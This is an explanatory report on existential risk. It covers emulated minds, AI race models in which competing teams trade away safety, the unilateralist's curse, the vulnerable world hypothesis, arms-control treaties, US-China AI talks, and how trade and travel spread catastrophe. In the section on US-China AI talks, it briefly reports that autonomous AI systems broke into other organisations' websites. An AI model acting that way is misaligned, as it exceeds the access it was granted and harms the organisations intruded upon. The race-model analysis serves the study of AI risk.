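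### Emulated people who suffer

Avoiding extinction would do little good if the survivors were miserable. Bostrom estimates that the accessible universe could support at least 10³⁴ years of biological human life, or at least 10⁵⁴ years if most minds run on computers. If both figures are roughly right, nearly all the happiness or suffering the future could contain would belong to digital minds. A civilization that mistreated most of them, however safe and rich it was, would be a flawed realization of humanity's potential.

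Mistreatment would also be easy to hide. Hanson noted that torture would leave no physical evidence, and that thieves who stole a single copy of someone might put millions of copies to work as slaves. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey about preserving people for possible revival, mentions the fear of running on an operating system owned by someone with different interests. This should be more worrying to people who firmly believe that the emulation would really be them.

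All of this assumes that emulated people would be conscious, but nobody knows whether they would be. If they are not, they presumably have no ethical weight, according to *Replication Ethics* (2017). Deleting them would then not wrong them, but a world in which they had replaced everyone else would contain no conscious experience. Doubt about whether they would be conscious is therefore a reason to worry less about mistreatment and more about replacement.

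Hanson and Caplan disagree about how bad it would be if emulated people replaced biological ones. In an exchange Caplan published on Econlib (2016), Hanson scored extinction at 2 and reaching the age of emulations at 5. He would still give the second outcome 4.9 if biological humans died out a year later. Caplan replied that such an extinction would be "the worst thing that ever happened".

Suppose emulation would cut the chance of total extinction from 20% to 10%, but in 15% of the surviving futures biological humans die out and apparently contented emulated people carry on. Existential risk would then fall to about 10% by Hanson's values but rise to 23.5% by Caplan's. Someone who cares about consciousness but not biology, and thinks there is a 40% chance that emulations are unconscious, would put it at 15.4%. If the emulated people were plainly miserable, most people with this third view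 would count all of those futures as catastrophes and also put the risk at 23.5%.

Some safeguards would be worthwhile on any of these views. Bostrom suggests keeping someone able to intervene if conditions deteriorate, and giving emulated people a way to end their lives if living becomes permanently worse than death. Hanson advises against treating them as property, because people who live and trade with their neighbours rarely rise up against them. Full equality is harder to design. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) caution that human norms will not always suit digital minds. For example, under one person, one vote, a candidate could win an election by copying herself a million times the night before. Countries would need to settle such rules before copying became cheap, because afterwards the largest families of copies could vote on them.

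## Global coordination as a check on races and dangerous technology

An economic argument in Bostrom's 2013 paper supports his quick "yes" to international cooperation in 2014. The paper describes protection from existential risk as a global public good, meaning that nobody can keep others from benefiting and one person's safety doesn't use up another's. Countries tend to supply too little of such goods because whoever pays for them receives only a small part of the benefit.

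Suppose a safeguard costs $100 billion and is worth $1 trillion to the people now alive. A country that receives 5% of the benefit would gain $50 billion, so it would refuse to pay for the safeguard by itself, even though the total benefit is ten times the cost. An alliance that receives 20% would gain $200 billion and might go ahead.

The shortage is worse because most of the people who would benefit are not yet born. If the safeguard cost $2 trillion, even a world government would turn it down if it served only its living citizens. Bostrom notes that future generations would be willing to pay enormous sums for a slight increase in our efforts, but they have no way to pay us. Coordination between countries can therefore correct only part of the problem.

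### The race model

A race also gives countries and companies a reason to act in ways that make the world less safe. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI.

Each team has a random level of ability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Its score is its ability minus s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, so only the winner's precautions matter. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A higher µ makes ability count for more relative to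 risk-taking, so a team gains less by skimping on safety.

If e and µ are both 1 and neither team knows how able either team is, two teams that take full precautions (s = 1) each have a 50% chance of winning and an expected payoff of 0.5. A team that lowers s to 0.99 raises its chance of winning to about 51% and accepts a 1% risk of disaster if it wins, which raises its expected payoff to about 0.505. The other team has the same incentive, so both keep lowering s until it reaches 0.5, where a further cut would no longer raise a team's payoff. Each team still has a 50% chance of winning, but the chance of disaster has risen from zero to 50%, and each team's expected payoff has halved.

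When nobody knows any team's ability, n teams settle at a safety level of s = µ/(en), or at full safety if µ/(en) is 1 or more. The table gives the chance of disaster when µ is 2, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's ability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
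| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity both raise the risk in this model. More surprisingly, information about ability can also raise it. A team that learns it is weak can win only by taking more risk, so it takes fewer precautions. With two teams and full enmity, a team that knows only its own ability sets its level of precautions, s, at half that ability. If everyone's ability is public, the leader's precautions depend on its lead. At full enmity, a leader ahead by 0.3 can set s no higher than 0.3, because being more careful would give the second team a reason to overtake it. Teams that don't know who is ahead have neither of these reasons to reduce their precautions.

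In some cases, though, making abilities public reduces the danger. When µ and e are both 0.5, two teams face a 67% chance of disaster if all abilities are public and 78% if each team knows only its own. Extra teams can also reduce the danger. When µ is 4, e is 0.5, and abilities are private, the risk is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five, because the best of five teams is less likely to be weak.

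Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, agreeing on common aims, merging teams and keeping rivals ignorant of each other's work. The first three seem sensible, but the case for the fourth is weaker. The model assumes that teams' information is accurate. In the late 1950s, many American officials feared that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, until satellite photographs showed that it had only a few, which removed one reason to race. Rivals also need to know something about each other's work to check that both are keeping an agreement.

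### What later models change

The original model does not account for how long the race takes. *To Regulate or Not* (2020), by The Anh Han and colleagues, adds this factor and follows a population of developers who copy whatever strategy is doing well. If someone can win the race quickly, developers who ignore safety tend to win, and regulation can make everyone better off. If the race is long, compulsory precautions can do more harm than good by delaying useful technology. That conclusion is about overall welfare, and it carries less weight when the possible accident is extinction. In a 2022 paper, Han and colleagues found that voluntary safety pledges could avoid excessive regulation if developers who broke them faced penalties.

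Robert Trager and colleagues, also in 2022, examined how safety research affects a race. A discovery that makes precautions more effective may lead competitors to take fewer of them. A small change to the two-team example shows how. Suppose that researchers find a way to cut the risk at every level of precaution by a fifth, so the chance of disaster becomes 0.8 × (1 − s). Starting from the old level of s = 0.5, each team now loses less by taking fewer precautions. They settle at s = 0.25, and the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 60%. If both teams had agreed to keep s at 0.5, it would have fallen to 40%. In a close race, technical safety work may therefore do little good without coordination.

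### The unilateralist's curse

Actors who share a goal can also cause a disaster. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, considered a group of people who all want the common good and can each take some action alone, such as publishing a discovery that might help terrorists. If each person follows her own judgement, somebody will act more often than is best for everyone, because only one person has to underestimate the harm.

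Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, compares the curse to auctions, where the winner may well have paid too much because everyone else valued the item less. If an action is harmful, and each of n people independently has a probability q of wrongly thinking it is good, the chance that at least one of them acts is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

| People able to act | Each errs 1% of the time | Each errs 5% of the time |
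|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% |
| 5 | 5% | 23% |
| 20 | 18% | 64% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

To keep the chance that at least one of 20 people errs at 5%, each person could err only about once in 390 decisions. Requiring a majority vote reduces the risk much more. If five people each err 5% of the time, the chance of a harmful action is 23% when any one of them can act alone, but about 0.1% when a majority must agree. However, the errors may not be independent. Scientists who have read the same flawed paper are likely to make the same mistake, in which case a vote helps less and adding more scientists raises the risk less.

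In an encyclopedia entry on the curse, Schubert (2022) gives three examples: leaking information about weapons, a single country's decision to cool the climate artificially, and the introduction of rabbits to Australia. Schubert suggests that members of a group should decide together, discuss a plan before acting, or defer to other members. Deferring is close to what Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg call a principle of conformity.

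An essay called *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that people who act alone have often done good. It quotes the 2016 paper's admission that history does not clearly support the principle. This is a serious objection to conformity as a general rule. Letting anyone veto a project can also block good ones. If five people each wrongly object 5% of the time, independently of one another, they would block a good project 23% of the time. But history is a poor guide to actions that could end civilisation, because nobody would be left to record the failures. The case for conformity is strongest when an action is irreversible and waiting does little harm.

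### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In the urn analogy, humanity has not drawn a black ball yet, and Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) asks what would happen if it did. Bostrom imagines that the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, had discovered that anyone could make an atomic bomb from glass, a metal object and a battery. Szilard could not persuade other physicists to stop publishing without explaining why, which would spread the secret. Even if the United States closed its physics departments, students would guess the reason, and somebody who opposed the ban might publish the secret, which would be another case of the unilateralist's curse. Scientists abroad would eventually make the same discovery.

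The hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, the world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary widely. A few people, whom he calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilisation even if doing so harmed them greatly.

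Bostrom distinguishes four types of vulnerability.

- Type 1: individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction, as with the easy bomb.
- Type 2a: powerful states can cause devastation and have a reason to do so, for instance because whoever strikes first would win.
- Type 2b: very many people each gain from doing a little damage, and the total is devastating. A more severe form of global warming would be an example.
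- Type 0: a technology has a hidden danger that its inventors discover too late. In 1954, an American hydrogen bomb test released two and a half times the predicted energy because the designers had misunderstood one of the reactions.

Policing is the main remedy for Type 1. If one person in 10 million belonged to the apocalyptic residual, there would be about 800 such people worldwide. If each made one attempt and the police stopped 99.9% of attempts, the chance that at least one succeeded would still be 55%. Stopping 99.99% would reduce the chance to 8%. This is why Bostrom thinks a general defence against such inventions would require constant worldwide surveillance, perhaps in place before anyone made the discovery. It would also require global governance, because a country with perfect policing could still suffer from an attack that began elsewhere. The need for global governance is more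 direct in Type 2a, because the dangerous actors are states, which no national police force can restrain.

Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. His threshold for devastation is the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output lasting over a decade, which is far less severe than existential catastrophe. A world could be vulnerable in this sense and still be very likely to recover. The argument therefore supports drastic measures against existential risk less strongly than it first appears to, and those measures could themselves lead to tyranny.

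Narrower measures could deal with some of the same dangers. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else would need a machine to make it. This would protect against one route to an engineered pandemic without universal surveillance, but it would do nothing about an invention nobody had foreseen.

### What three treaties achieved

Governments have so far managed some global dangers with far weaker powers than those Bostrom describes. Their greatest success is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Every country has joined, and together they have eliminated about 99% of the production and use of the controlled chemicals. A United Nations assessment in 2022 expected the ozone layer over most of the world to return to its 1980 level by about 2040.

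Some producers violated the Montreal Protocol. In 2018, Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had risen by about a quarter since 2012. Other scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the Chinese government acted. Scientists could detect the cheating because CFC-11 spreads through the atmosphere. The protocol also had unusual advantages. A small number of companies made most of the chemicals, substitutes were available, rich countries helped poor ones pay for the change, and members restricted trade in the chemicals with non-members.

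Nuclear weapons are harder to control because states believe they need them for survival. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. Nine countries have them today, and Bostrom partly credits treaties and other efforts to stop their spread. The main agreement is the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which most countries gave up the right to build nuclear weapons and accepted inspections. But India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea joined, withdrew in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Iraq ran a secret programme while a member, and inspectors discovered its full extent only after the 1991 Gulf War.

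The treaty is not the only reason more countries haven't built nuclear weapons. Weapons-grade material is difficult to make, and many countries rely on an ally's nuclear weapons for protection. The treaty did little to stop the existing nuclear powers from building more. The world had about 70,000 warheads at the peak of the Cold War, and has about 12,000 now. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. According to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), the American, Chinese and Russian leaders met together for the first time that November, but agreed only to keep discussing how to reduce nuclear risks.

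The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is the weakest of the three. It made biological weapons disreputable, and no government now openly claims to have them. But it has no inspection system, and negotiations to create one collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. The Soviet Union secretly continued its vast weapons programme for nearly two decades, and Western governments learned the programme's true scale mainly from defectors. A weapons laboratory can look much like a vaccine laboratory, and it doesn't release a chemical that scientists can measure from another continent.

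These cases suggest that not every global danger requires unprecedented governance. The ozone problem had the structure of a Type 2b vulnerability, and ordinary diplomacy largely solved it. But the treaties worked best where violations were easy to see and countries gave up little by complying, and the technologies that worry Bostrom most may meet neither condition. The small number of nuclear states is also less reassuring about existential risk than it seems, because a war between two of them could be catastrophic even if no other country ever built a bomb.

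### Agreements on advanced AI

No treaty yet limits the development of advanced AI. In 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledged that the most capable AI systems could cause catastrophic harm but imposed no obligations. The Council of Europe opened a binding convention for signature in 2024, but it is mainly about human rights and the rule of law, and it exempts national security.

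The most important recent talks are between the United States and China, the two leading AI powers. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, their governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about serious incidents. According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), it was unclear which incidents would count as serious or what each side would have to tell the other.

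The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. Autonomous AI systems from OpenAI had recently broken into other organisations' websites. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche asks how, if such a system entered sensitive Chinese or American infrastructure, one government would convince the other that the intrusion was not a deliberate attack. A hotline would at least let them talk, but each government would first have to find out about the incident. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology policy specialist Paul Triolo says both countries would need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents, and then an agreed threshold for notifying each other.

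Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. This went further than the 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. In its account, China said only that AI should remain under human control and did not mention military limits, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* ("An algorithm must not decide on life and death"). The American government has not explained whether a person must approve each attack or only the operation as a whole.

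Trump also announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ reported that he gave no details of what they would contain or when the two countries would negotiate them. He has separately said that the United States opposes any form of "globalist regulation" of AI. Kyle Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, told the AFP news agency before the Shenzhen meeting that an AI arms control treaty was very unlikely in the foreseeable future.

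Military contacts have advanced somewhat further. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that US and Chinese defence officials held two days of talks on crisis communication in early November, and that another group met in Shanghai later that month to discuss unsafe encounters between their forces. A memorandum on preventing accidents was still unfinished. When the article appeared on 3 December, Trump and Xi were due to meet within days, for the fourth time that year.

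The United States and China are still racing. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent argues that American laboratories must keep their lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models. His argument is partly consistent with the race model, in which a larger lead lets the front-runner be more careful. But the restrictions could also increase enmity, which would make it less careful. VOA reports that Chris McGuire, a former American security official, told a Council on Foreign Relations panel that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. In the model, the leader takes the fewest precautions when its rival is close behind.

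Sharing methods for testing AI models before release is probably the most useful measure under discussion. Bessent said before the Shenzhen meeting that he expected the two sides to exchange such methods. These methods could make both countries' systems safer without revealing how to build more powerful ones. Exchanging test results would be more sensitive, since they would also show each side how close its rival was. The talks have created ways to communicate in a crisis, but neither country has yet agreed to develop AI more slowly or to let the other check its precautions.

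### How coordination can backfire

An agreement can make people feel safer than they are. Suppose the chance of a serious biological attack is 1% a year and defences stop half of all attacks, leaving a 0.5% risk of a successful one. A new treaty cuts the chance of an attack to 0.8%, but governments relax and let their defences decline until these stop only 30% of attacks. The risk is then 0.56%, slightly higher than before. A treaty without inspections is particularly likely to have this effect, because its members can't tell how much it protects them.

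Other agreements restrain only the careful teams, which can increase the risk. In the race model with full enmity and public abilities, a leader ahead by 0.5 takes half of full precautions, so the chance of disaster is 50%. If the leader joins a pause that lowers its ability by 0.3 and its rival ignores the pause, the lead shrinks to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. A pause that slowed both teams equally would preserve the lead and leave the risk at 50%. In this model, only an agreement on precautions would lower the risk, although in practice a pause would give safety researchers more time. The negotiators of the Montreal Protocol reduced the problem of partial membership by delaying the treaty's start until it had at least 11 members that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals.

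Bostrom warned in 2013 that governments could exploit speculative risks to justify attacks on others, oppressive security services or restrictions on civil liberties, and that this could easily increase existential risk overall. The United States and its allies justified the invasion of Iraq in 2003 largely by claiming that it had weapons of mass destruction, which it no longer had. A body that enforces rules on dangerous technology would therefore need a reliable way to check accusations before anyone acts on them.

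Pooling research reduces the number of competitors, but it may also produce the dangerous technology sooner. Britain and the United States combined their work on the atomic bomb in 1943, which removed any race between them and helped the project succeed within two years. It didn't stop the Soviet Union from building its own bomb, and by Bostrom's account, Soviet spies inside the project saved that effort a year or two. If merging AI projects cut the risk from corner-cutting by 4 percentage points but brought the technology forward by three years, and each lost year of preparation added 1.5 points, the total risk would rise by half a point. The partners could avoid this by also agreeing to a slower pace, but they would find it hard to keep to that pace if an outside rival was catching up.

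## How economic and physical interdependence spreads or dampens catastrophe

Links between countries through trade, travel and shared infrastructure spread some disasters and soften others, so their effect on risk depends on the hazard. Most of the evidence concerns global catastrophes. In *No Place to Hide?*, Jehn, Rössler and colleagues (2026) usually use this term for events that kill at least 10% of the world's population, today more than 800 million people, within months or years. Humanity could recover from a disaster on that scale, so it need not be existential.

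### How links absorb losses and pass them on

Suppose ten countries each have enough reserves to absorb a loss of 10 units. A country struck by disaster splits the loss equally with its trading partners, and any country whose share exceeds 10 units fails. The table shows how many countries fail.

| Partners of the stricken country | Loss of 40 | Loss of 120 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
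| 3 | 0 | 4 |
| 9 | 0 | 10 |

When one country loses 40, sharing the loss with one partner brings both down, while sharing it with three lets all four survive. If all ten countries share losses, they can absorb up to 100, the sum of their reserves, but a larger loss brings them all down.

*Systemic Risk in Financial Networks* (2020), a survey of research on banks, describes financial networks as "robust-yet-fragile". In one model it covers, linking every bank to every other works best when shocks are mostly small, and having no links works best when large shocks are likely.

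Suppose that losses of 40 are twenty times as common as losses of 120. Over 21 disasters, unlinked countries suffer 21 failures, one at a time. Fully linked countries withstand the twenty smaller losses, but the larger one makes all ten countries fail at once, leaving nobody to help. The links therefore reduce the average damage, but someone worried about existential risk might still oppose them, because the rare total failure matters most.

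More realistic models differ on how the number of links affects risk. In the model in *Systemic risk in interbank networks* (2021), adding links makes contagion more likely up to a threshold and less likely beyond it. Lorenz and Battiston (2007), in *Systemic risk in a network fragility model*, assumed that a weakened institution tends to keep weakening and found the reverse, with extra links lowering the risk up to an intermediate density and raising it after that. The shape of the network also matters. *How connected is too connected?* (2019) models companies that supply one another and reports that collapse is more abrupt when a few central companies hold the network together. There is therefore no single safe level of connection that governments could aim for.

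Failure in these models means bankruptcy, which people survive. Governments also limited the 2008 financial crisis by lending to banks from outside the banking system. If a disaster exhausted every country's reserves, no outside lender would be left.

### Shipping routes, power grids and software

Many links run through a few places or depend on one system. Jehn and colleagues give the Strait of Hormuz, the Panama Canal, GPS satellites, undersea cables and Taiwan's chip factories as examples. Some such chokepoints lie near volcanoes, particularly in South-East Asia, the Mediterranean and western North America. In 2022, the Hunga Tonga volcano produced the most intense eruption that modern instruments have recorded. It cut Tonga's undersea cables but did little damage elsewhere, because it was in the middle of the Pacific. A much smaller eruption beside a busy shipping strait could disrupt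 trade around the world.

Linked power grids help countries cope with failures but also let failures spread. Europe's cross-border lines let countries send each other power when a power station fails. In April 2025, a fault spread within seconds and blacked out Spain and Portugal, but power from France and Morocco then helped to restart the Spanish grid.

Shared software gives less of this protection, because the neighbours who might help can fail at the same time. In July 2024 a faulty update from CrowdStrike, a security company, crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded thousands of flights. Older equipment can be safer. After Russian cyberattacks, Ukraine returned parts of its grid to manual control, which operators of fully digital grids may be unable to do.

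None of these failures came close to being a global catastrophe. A loss of electricity that lasted for months across several continents might come close, because it would disrupt the fuel, fertiliser and transport that farms and cities depend on. Even then, extinction would be unlikely. Jehn and colleagues report that regions whose farmers use little fertiliser or pesticide would probably keep growing about as much food as they do now. The larger existential danger would be that industrial civilisation never recovered.

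### Food after a harvest failure

Trade in food is most useful when one region's harvest fails and another's does not. After the Tambora volcano erupted in Indonesia in 1815 and cooled much of the world, imports from Russia helped avert famine in Europe. But trade can only help if some region has a surplus. The next table uses invented figures for ten countries with 100 million people each. Two countries each grow enough food for 200 million people, and the other eight each grow enough for 80 million.

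| Harvest | People fed with trade | People fed if trade stops |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1,000 million | 840 million |
| One importing country loses half | 1,000 million | 800 million |
| Every country loses 40% | 624 million | 584 million |
| Every country loses 60% | 416 million | 416 million |

Trade saves 200 million people when the failure is local but only 40 million when every harvest falls by 40%. If every harvest falls by 60%, it saves nobody, because even the exporters can't feed themselves. Trade never reduces the number fed in this example, but relying on it creates a danger, because the importing countries might have grown more of their own food if they had never been able to buy it.

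The best-known estimates of famine after nuclear war come from Lili Xia and colleagues, who modelled how smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and reduce harvests. According to the review *Extinction of the human species*, they estimated that more than 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between Russia and the United States. Xia and colleagues assumed that international food trade would stop. The review also cites Reisner and colleagues, who expect much less soot to reach the upper atmosphere and therefore a milder outcome.

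In a 2024 paper, Morgan Rivers and colleagues concluded that keeping trade open and changing what people grow and eat could reduce the famine. Much of the benefit comes from new foods, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of trade. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* finds that an adequate diet would be technically possible even after a war that put 150 million tonnes of soot into the atmosphere, but treats the survival of trade as a major uncertainty.

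Governments might well stop trading when trade is needed most. In 2007 and 2008, India, Vietnam and other countries restricted rice exports to protect their own consumers, and the world price roughly tripled within months without a global harvest failure. Jehn and colleagues warn that such bans can cause further shortages among many trading partners, and recommend that countries agree before a catastrophe on how to keep trade going.

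Five billion deaths would still leave about three billion people alive. According to the extinction review, nuclear war is unlikely to directly cause extinction. For existential risk, trade may therefore matter most in the years after the famine, when survivors would need fuel, medicine and spare parts to rebuild.

### Travel and pandemics

More travel spreads a new disease faster, but it can also spread immunity. In *Increased frequency of travel in the presence of cross-immunity*, Thompson, Thompson and colleagues (2019) modelled a mild strain spreading through linked populations, followed by a more dangerous relative. People who had caught the mild strain were partly protected against the dangerous one. Frequent travel carried the mild strain to more people, so a major epidemic of the dangerous strain became less likely and could be smaller. The researchers suggest this may be one reason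 no pandemic since 1918 has been as severe as that year's influenza.

A simplified example with invented figures shows how this works. In a population without immunity, each person with the dangerous strain infects two others, and a single case has about a 50% chance of starting a major epidemic. The mild strain infects 80% of people in any region it reaches, and those who have had it are 70% less likely to catch the dangerous strain. Each dangerous case in such a region therefore infects 2 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3), or 0.88, people, so the outbreak dies out. Suppose the mild strain starts in one of two regions, and the dangerous strain is equally likely to appear in either.

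| Earlier exposure | No travel between regions | Frequent travel |
|---|---|---|
| A mild strain came first | 25% chance of an epidemic, in one region | No major epidemic |
| None, because the pathogen is new | 50% chance, in one region | 50% chance, in both regions |

Travel is protective in the first row and harmful in the second, which better describes most engineered pathogens. *The effect of the definition of 'pandemic' on quantitative assessments*, which extends this kind of model to ten regions, notes that people are less likely to have partial immunity to pathogens that are new to humans. A designer could also alter a familiar virus to evade existing immunity, or release it in many cities at once. Even with natural diseases, spreading a mild strain more widely gives it more chances to evolve into a dangerous one.

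Ordinary reductions in travel have little effect on pandemics. Clemens and Ginn (2020), in *Global Mobility and the Threat of Pandemics*, compared epidemic models with data from the influenza pandemics of 1889, 1918, 1957 and 2009, and concluded that less travel before a pandemic would make the disease arrive slightly later but do almost nothing to reduce the harm. A Center for Global Development press release, *New Research* (2020), puts the delay from halving travel at one to two weeks. The delay is short because infections grow exponentially. If cases double every week, there will be twice as many infected people who could travel a week later, which makes up for halving the number of trips.

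Stopping nearly all travel is much more effective. Jehn and colleagues report that during the Covid-19 pandemic, islands had 64.8 excess deaths per 100,000 people, compared with 194.3 elsewhere. Places that tried to keep the virus out or eliminate it, many of them islands, had slightly fewer deaths in 2020 and 2021 than in normal years. Longer border closures were associated with fewer deaths on islands but not elsewhere. A country's usual amount of travel therefore seems to matter less than whether it can close its borders in time. Closing them in time would be hardest with a virus like the one Bostrom imagined, which spreads widely before anyone falls seriously ill.

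Neither Covid-19 nor the 1918 influenza killed a tenth of humanity, so this evidence comes from outbreaks far below the threshold for global catastrophe. It is even weaker evidence about a disease that could kill everyone.

### Trade and the risk of war

Two countries that trade with each other have more to lose by fighting. Martin, Mayer and Thoenig (2008), in *Make Trade Not War?*, argue that trade with the rest of the world has the opposite effect, because a country with many other suppliers can more easily do without the one it is fighting.

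In their model, two governments bargain over a dispute, and each knows more than its rival about how well its own side would fare in a war. Both have a reason to exaggerate their strength to win concessions, and sometimes this bluffing prevents a settlement. In simplified notation, the chance that the dispute becomes an armed conflict is:

P = 1 − (C/V)², where C = a + b × (trade with each other) − c × (trade with everyone else)

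V measures how little the two sides know about each other's prospects. C is the combined cost of war to both sides, and trade is measured as a share of national income. The constants a and b are positive because war destroys resources and disrupts trade between the combatants. The constant c is positive if war leaves their trade with other countries largely intact. Martin and colleagues tested this condition and found that conflict initially cuts trade between the combatants by more than 35%, and that this trade takes about 17 years to recover. The effect on their trade with other countries was small or undetectable.

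They then examined conflicts from 1950 to 2000. Their main sample has 223,788 observations, each covering one pair of countries in one year, and includes 1,223 conflicts. They compared each conflict with trade four years earlier and allowed for distance, democracy, alliances and previous fighting. For countries less than 1,000 kilometres apart, they estimated the yearly chance of conflict in 2000 at different levels of trade.

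| Trade between the pair | Trade with everyone else | Yearly chance of conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 level | 2000 level | 4.46% |
| 1970 level | 2000 level | 4.81% |
| 2000 level | 1970 level | 3.41% |
| 1970 level | 1970 level | 3.67% |

By this estimate, the growth of trade over thirty years raised the chance of conflict between close neighbours by about a fifth. For countries more than 2,000 kilometres apart, the effect was extremely small.

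Only 134 of the 1,223 conflicts were wars with at least 1,000 military deaths. The others were smaller uses of force, such as blockades, or displays of force, such as threatening troop movements. The pattern held when Martin and colleagues counted only wars, but other checks were less favourable. When they tracked the same pairs of countries over time, trade with other countries still raised the risk of conflict, but trade between the pair no longer lowered it. They attribute the missing benefit to poor trade records from countries in conflict.

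Later research has challenged the more surprising half of the result. In *Does Trade Integration Contribute to Peace?*, Jong-Wha Lee and Ju Hyun Pyun studied the same half-century and found that openness to the whole world also made conflict less likely. Since the two teams used similar data and reached opposite conclusions, the estimated effect of trade with other countries evidently depends on the statistical method. Trade agreements may also be a partial remedy. In a later paper, Martin, Mayer and their co-author argue that openness to many partners gives governments a stronger political reason to sign such agreements with each other, because it lowers the economic cost of war between them.

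A border clash is an existential threat only if it escalates, as one between nuclear powers such as India and Pakistan might. The greater danger is a war between large alliances. If every country belonged to one of two alliances, neither alliance would have anyone else to trade with, so in the model more trade between them always makes war less likely. This prediction may be the most important for existential risk, but it is also the hardest to test. There have been only two world wars, and the first followed decades of growing trade.

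The model gives a reason to worry when rivals start to trade less with each other and more with their friends, because both would then lose less from a war with each other. This would apply to the United States and China if they continue to separate their economies, although the estimates for distant countries suggest the effect on their risk of conflict would be small.

### Isolated survivors

Extinction requires a disaster to reach everyone. A remote community that grows its own food might survive a pandemic or famine that killed most of humanity. In 1918 the governor of American Samoa kept ships away, and nobody there died of influenza. Neighbouring Western Samoa let in a ship carrying infected passengers from New Zealand, and about a fifth of the population died.

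Southern islands also have advantages after a nuclear war. *Impact of the Tambora volcanic eruption of 1815 on islands* cites climate models in which Australia and New Zealand lose less of their food production than northern countries. The surrounding ocean keeps temperatures steadier, and no country in the Southern Hemisphere has nuclear weapons.

Jehn and colleagues found no place safe from every hazard. Australia came closest, though it depends on imported fuel and medicine and could become a target because of its alliance with the United States. The researchers compared countries partly by counting how often the literature mentioned them, which favours places that specialists have already studied. Vanuatu and the Solomon Islands grow more food than they need but have little industry. They could probably maintain traditional ways of life and so prevent human extinction, but might take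 a very long time to rebuild an industrial society.

New Zealand exports a great deal of food, but *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* finds that if nuclear war ended all its trade, its current output of frost-resistant crops could not feed its population. Its farms and transport also run largely on imported fuel. Integration has made the country richer and better equipped, but less able to cope without trade.

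The danger is greatest if refuges all come to depend on the same thing. Suppose ten refuges each have an independent 50% chance of surviving a disaster. The chance that none survives is about one in a thousand. Now suppose trade makes them richer and raises each one's chance to 80%, but leaves them all dependent on the same imported fuel, so they survive or fail together. Each refuge is safer, but the chance of losing them all has risen to 20%.

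Countries could avoid this and still trade in ordinary years by storing fuel, medicine and seeds, keeping manual controls on essential equipment, and rehearsing border closures. Jehn and colleagues describe this ability to disconnect as protective, whereas ordinary advice on resilience tends to favour openness. Private companies are unlikely to provide enough of it by themselves because it is another public good.

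## World government and the risk of permanent tyranny

Countries that trade and sign treaties with each other can still break those treaties or go to war. A world government could prevent this, but the more power it had to do so, the harder it would be to remove if it became a tyranny.

### Forms a singleton could take

A singleton is a world order with one unchallenged authority at the top. The only other requirement in *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) is that this authority control major matters such as taxation and territory. A singleton could therefore be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine that nobody could defy. Even a moral code might qualify if it required its followers to favour each other and had so many followers that everyone else had good reason to join.

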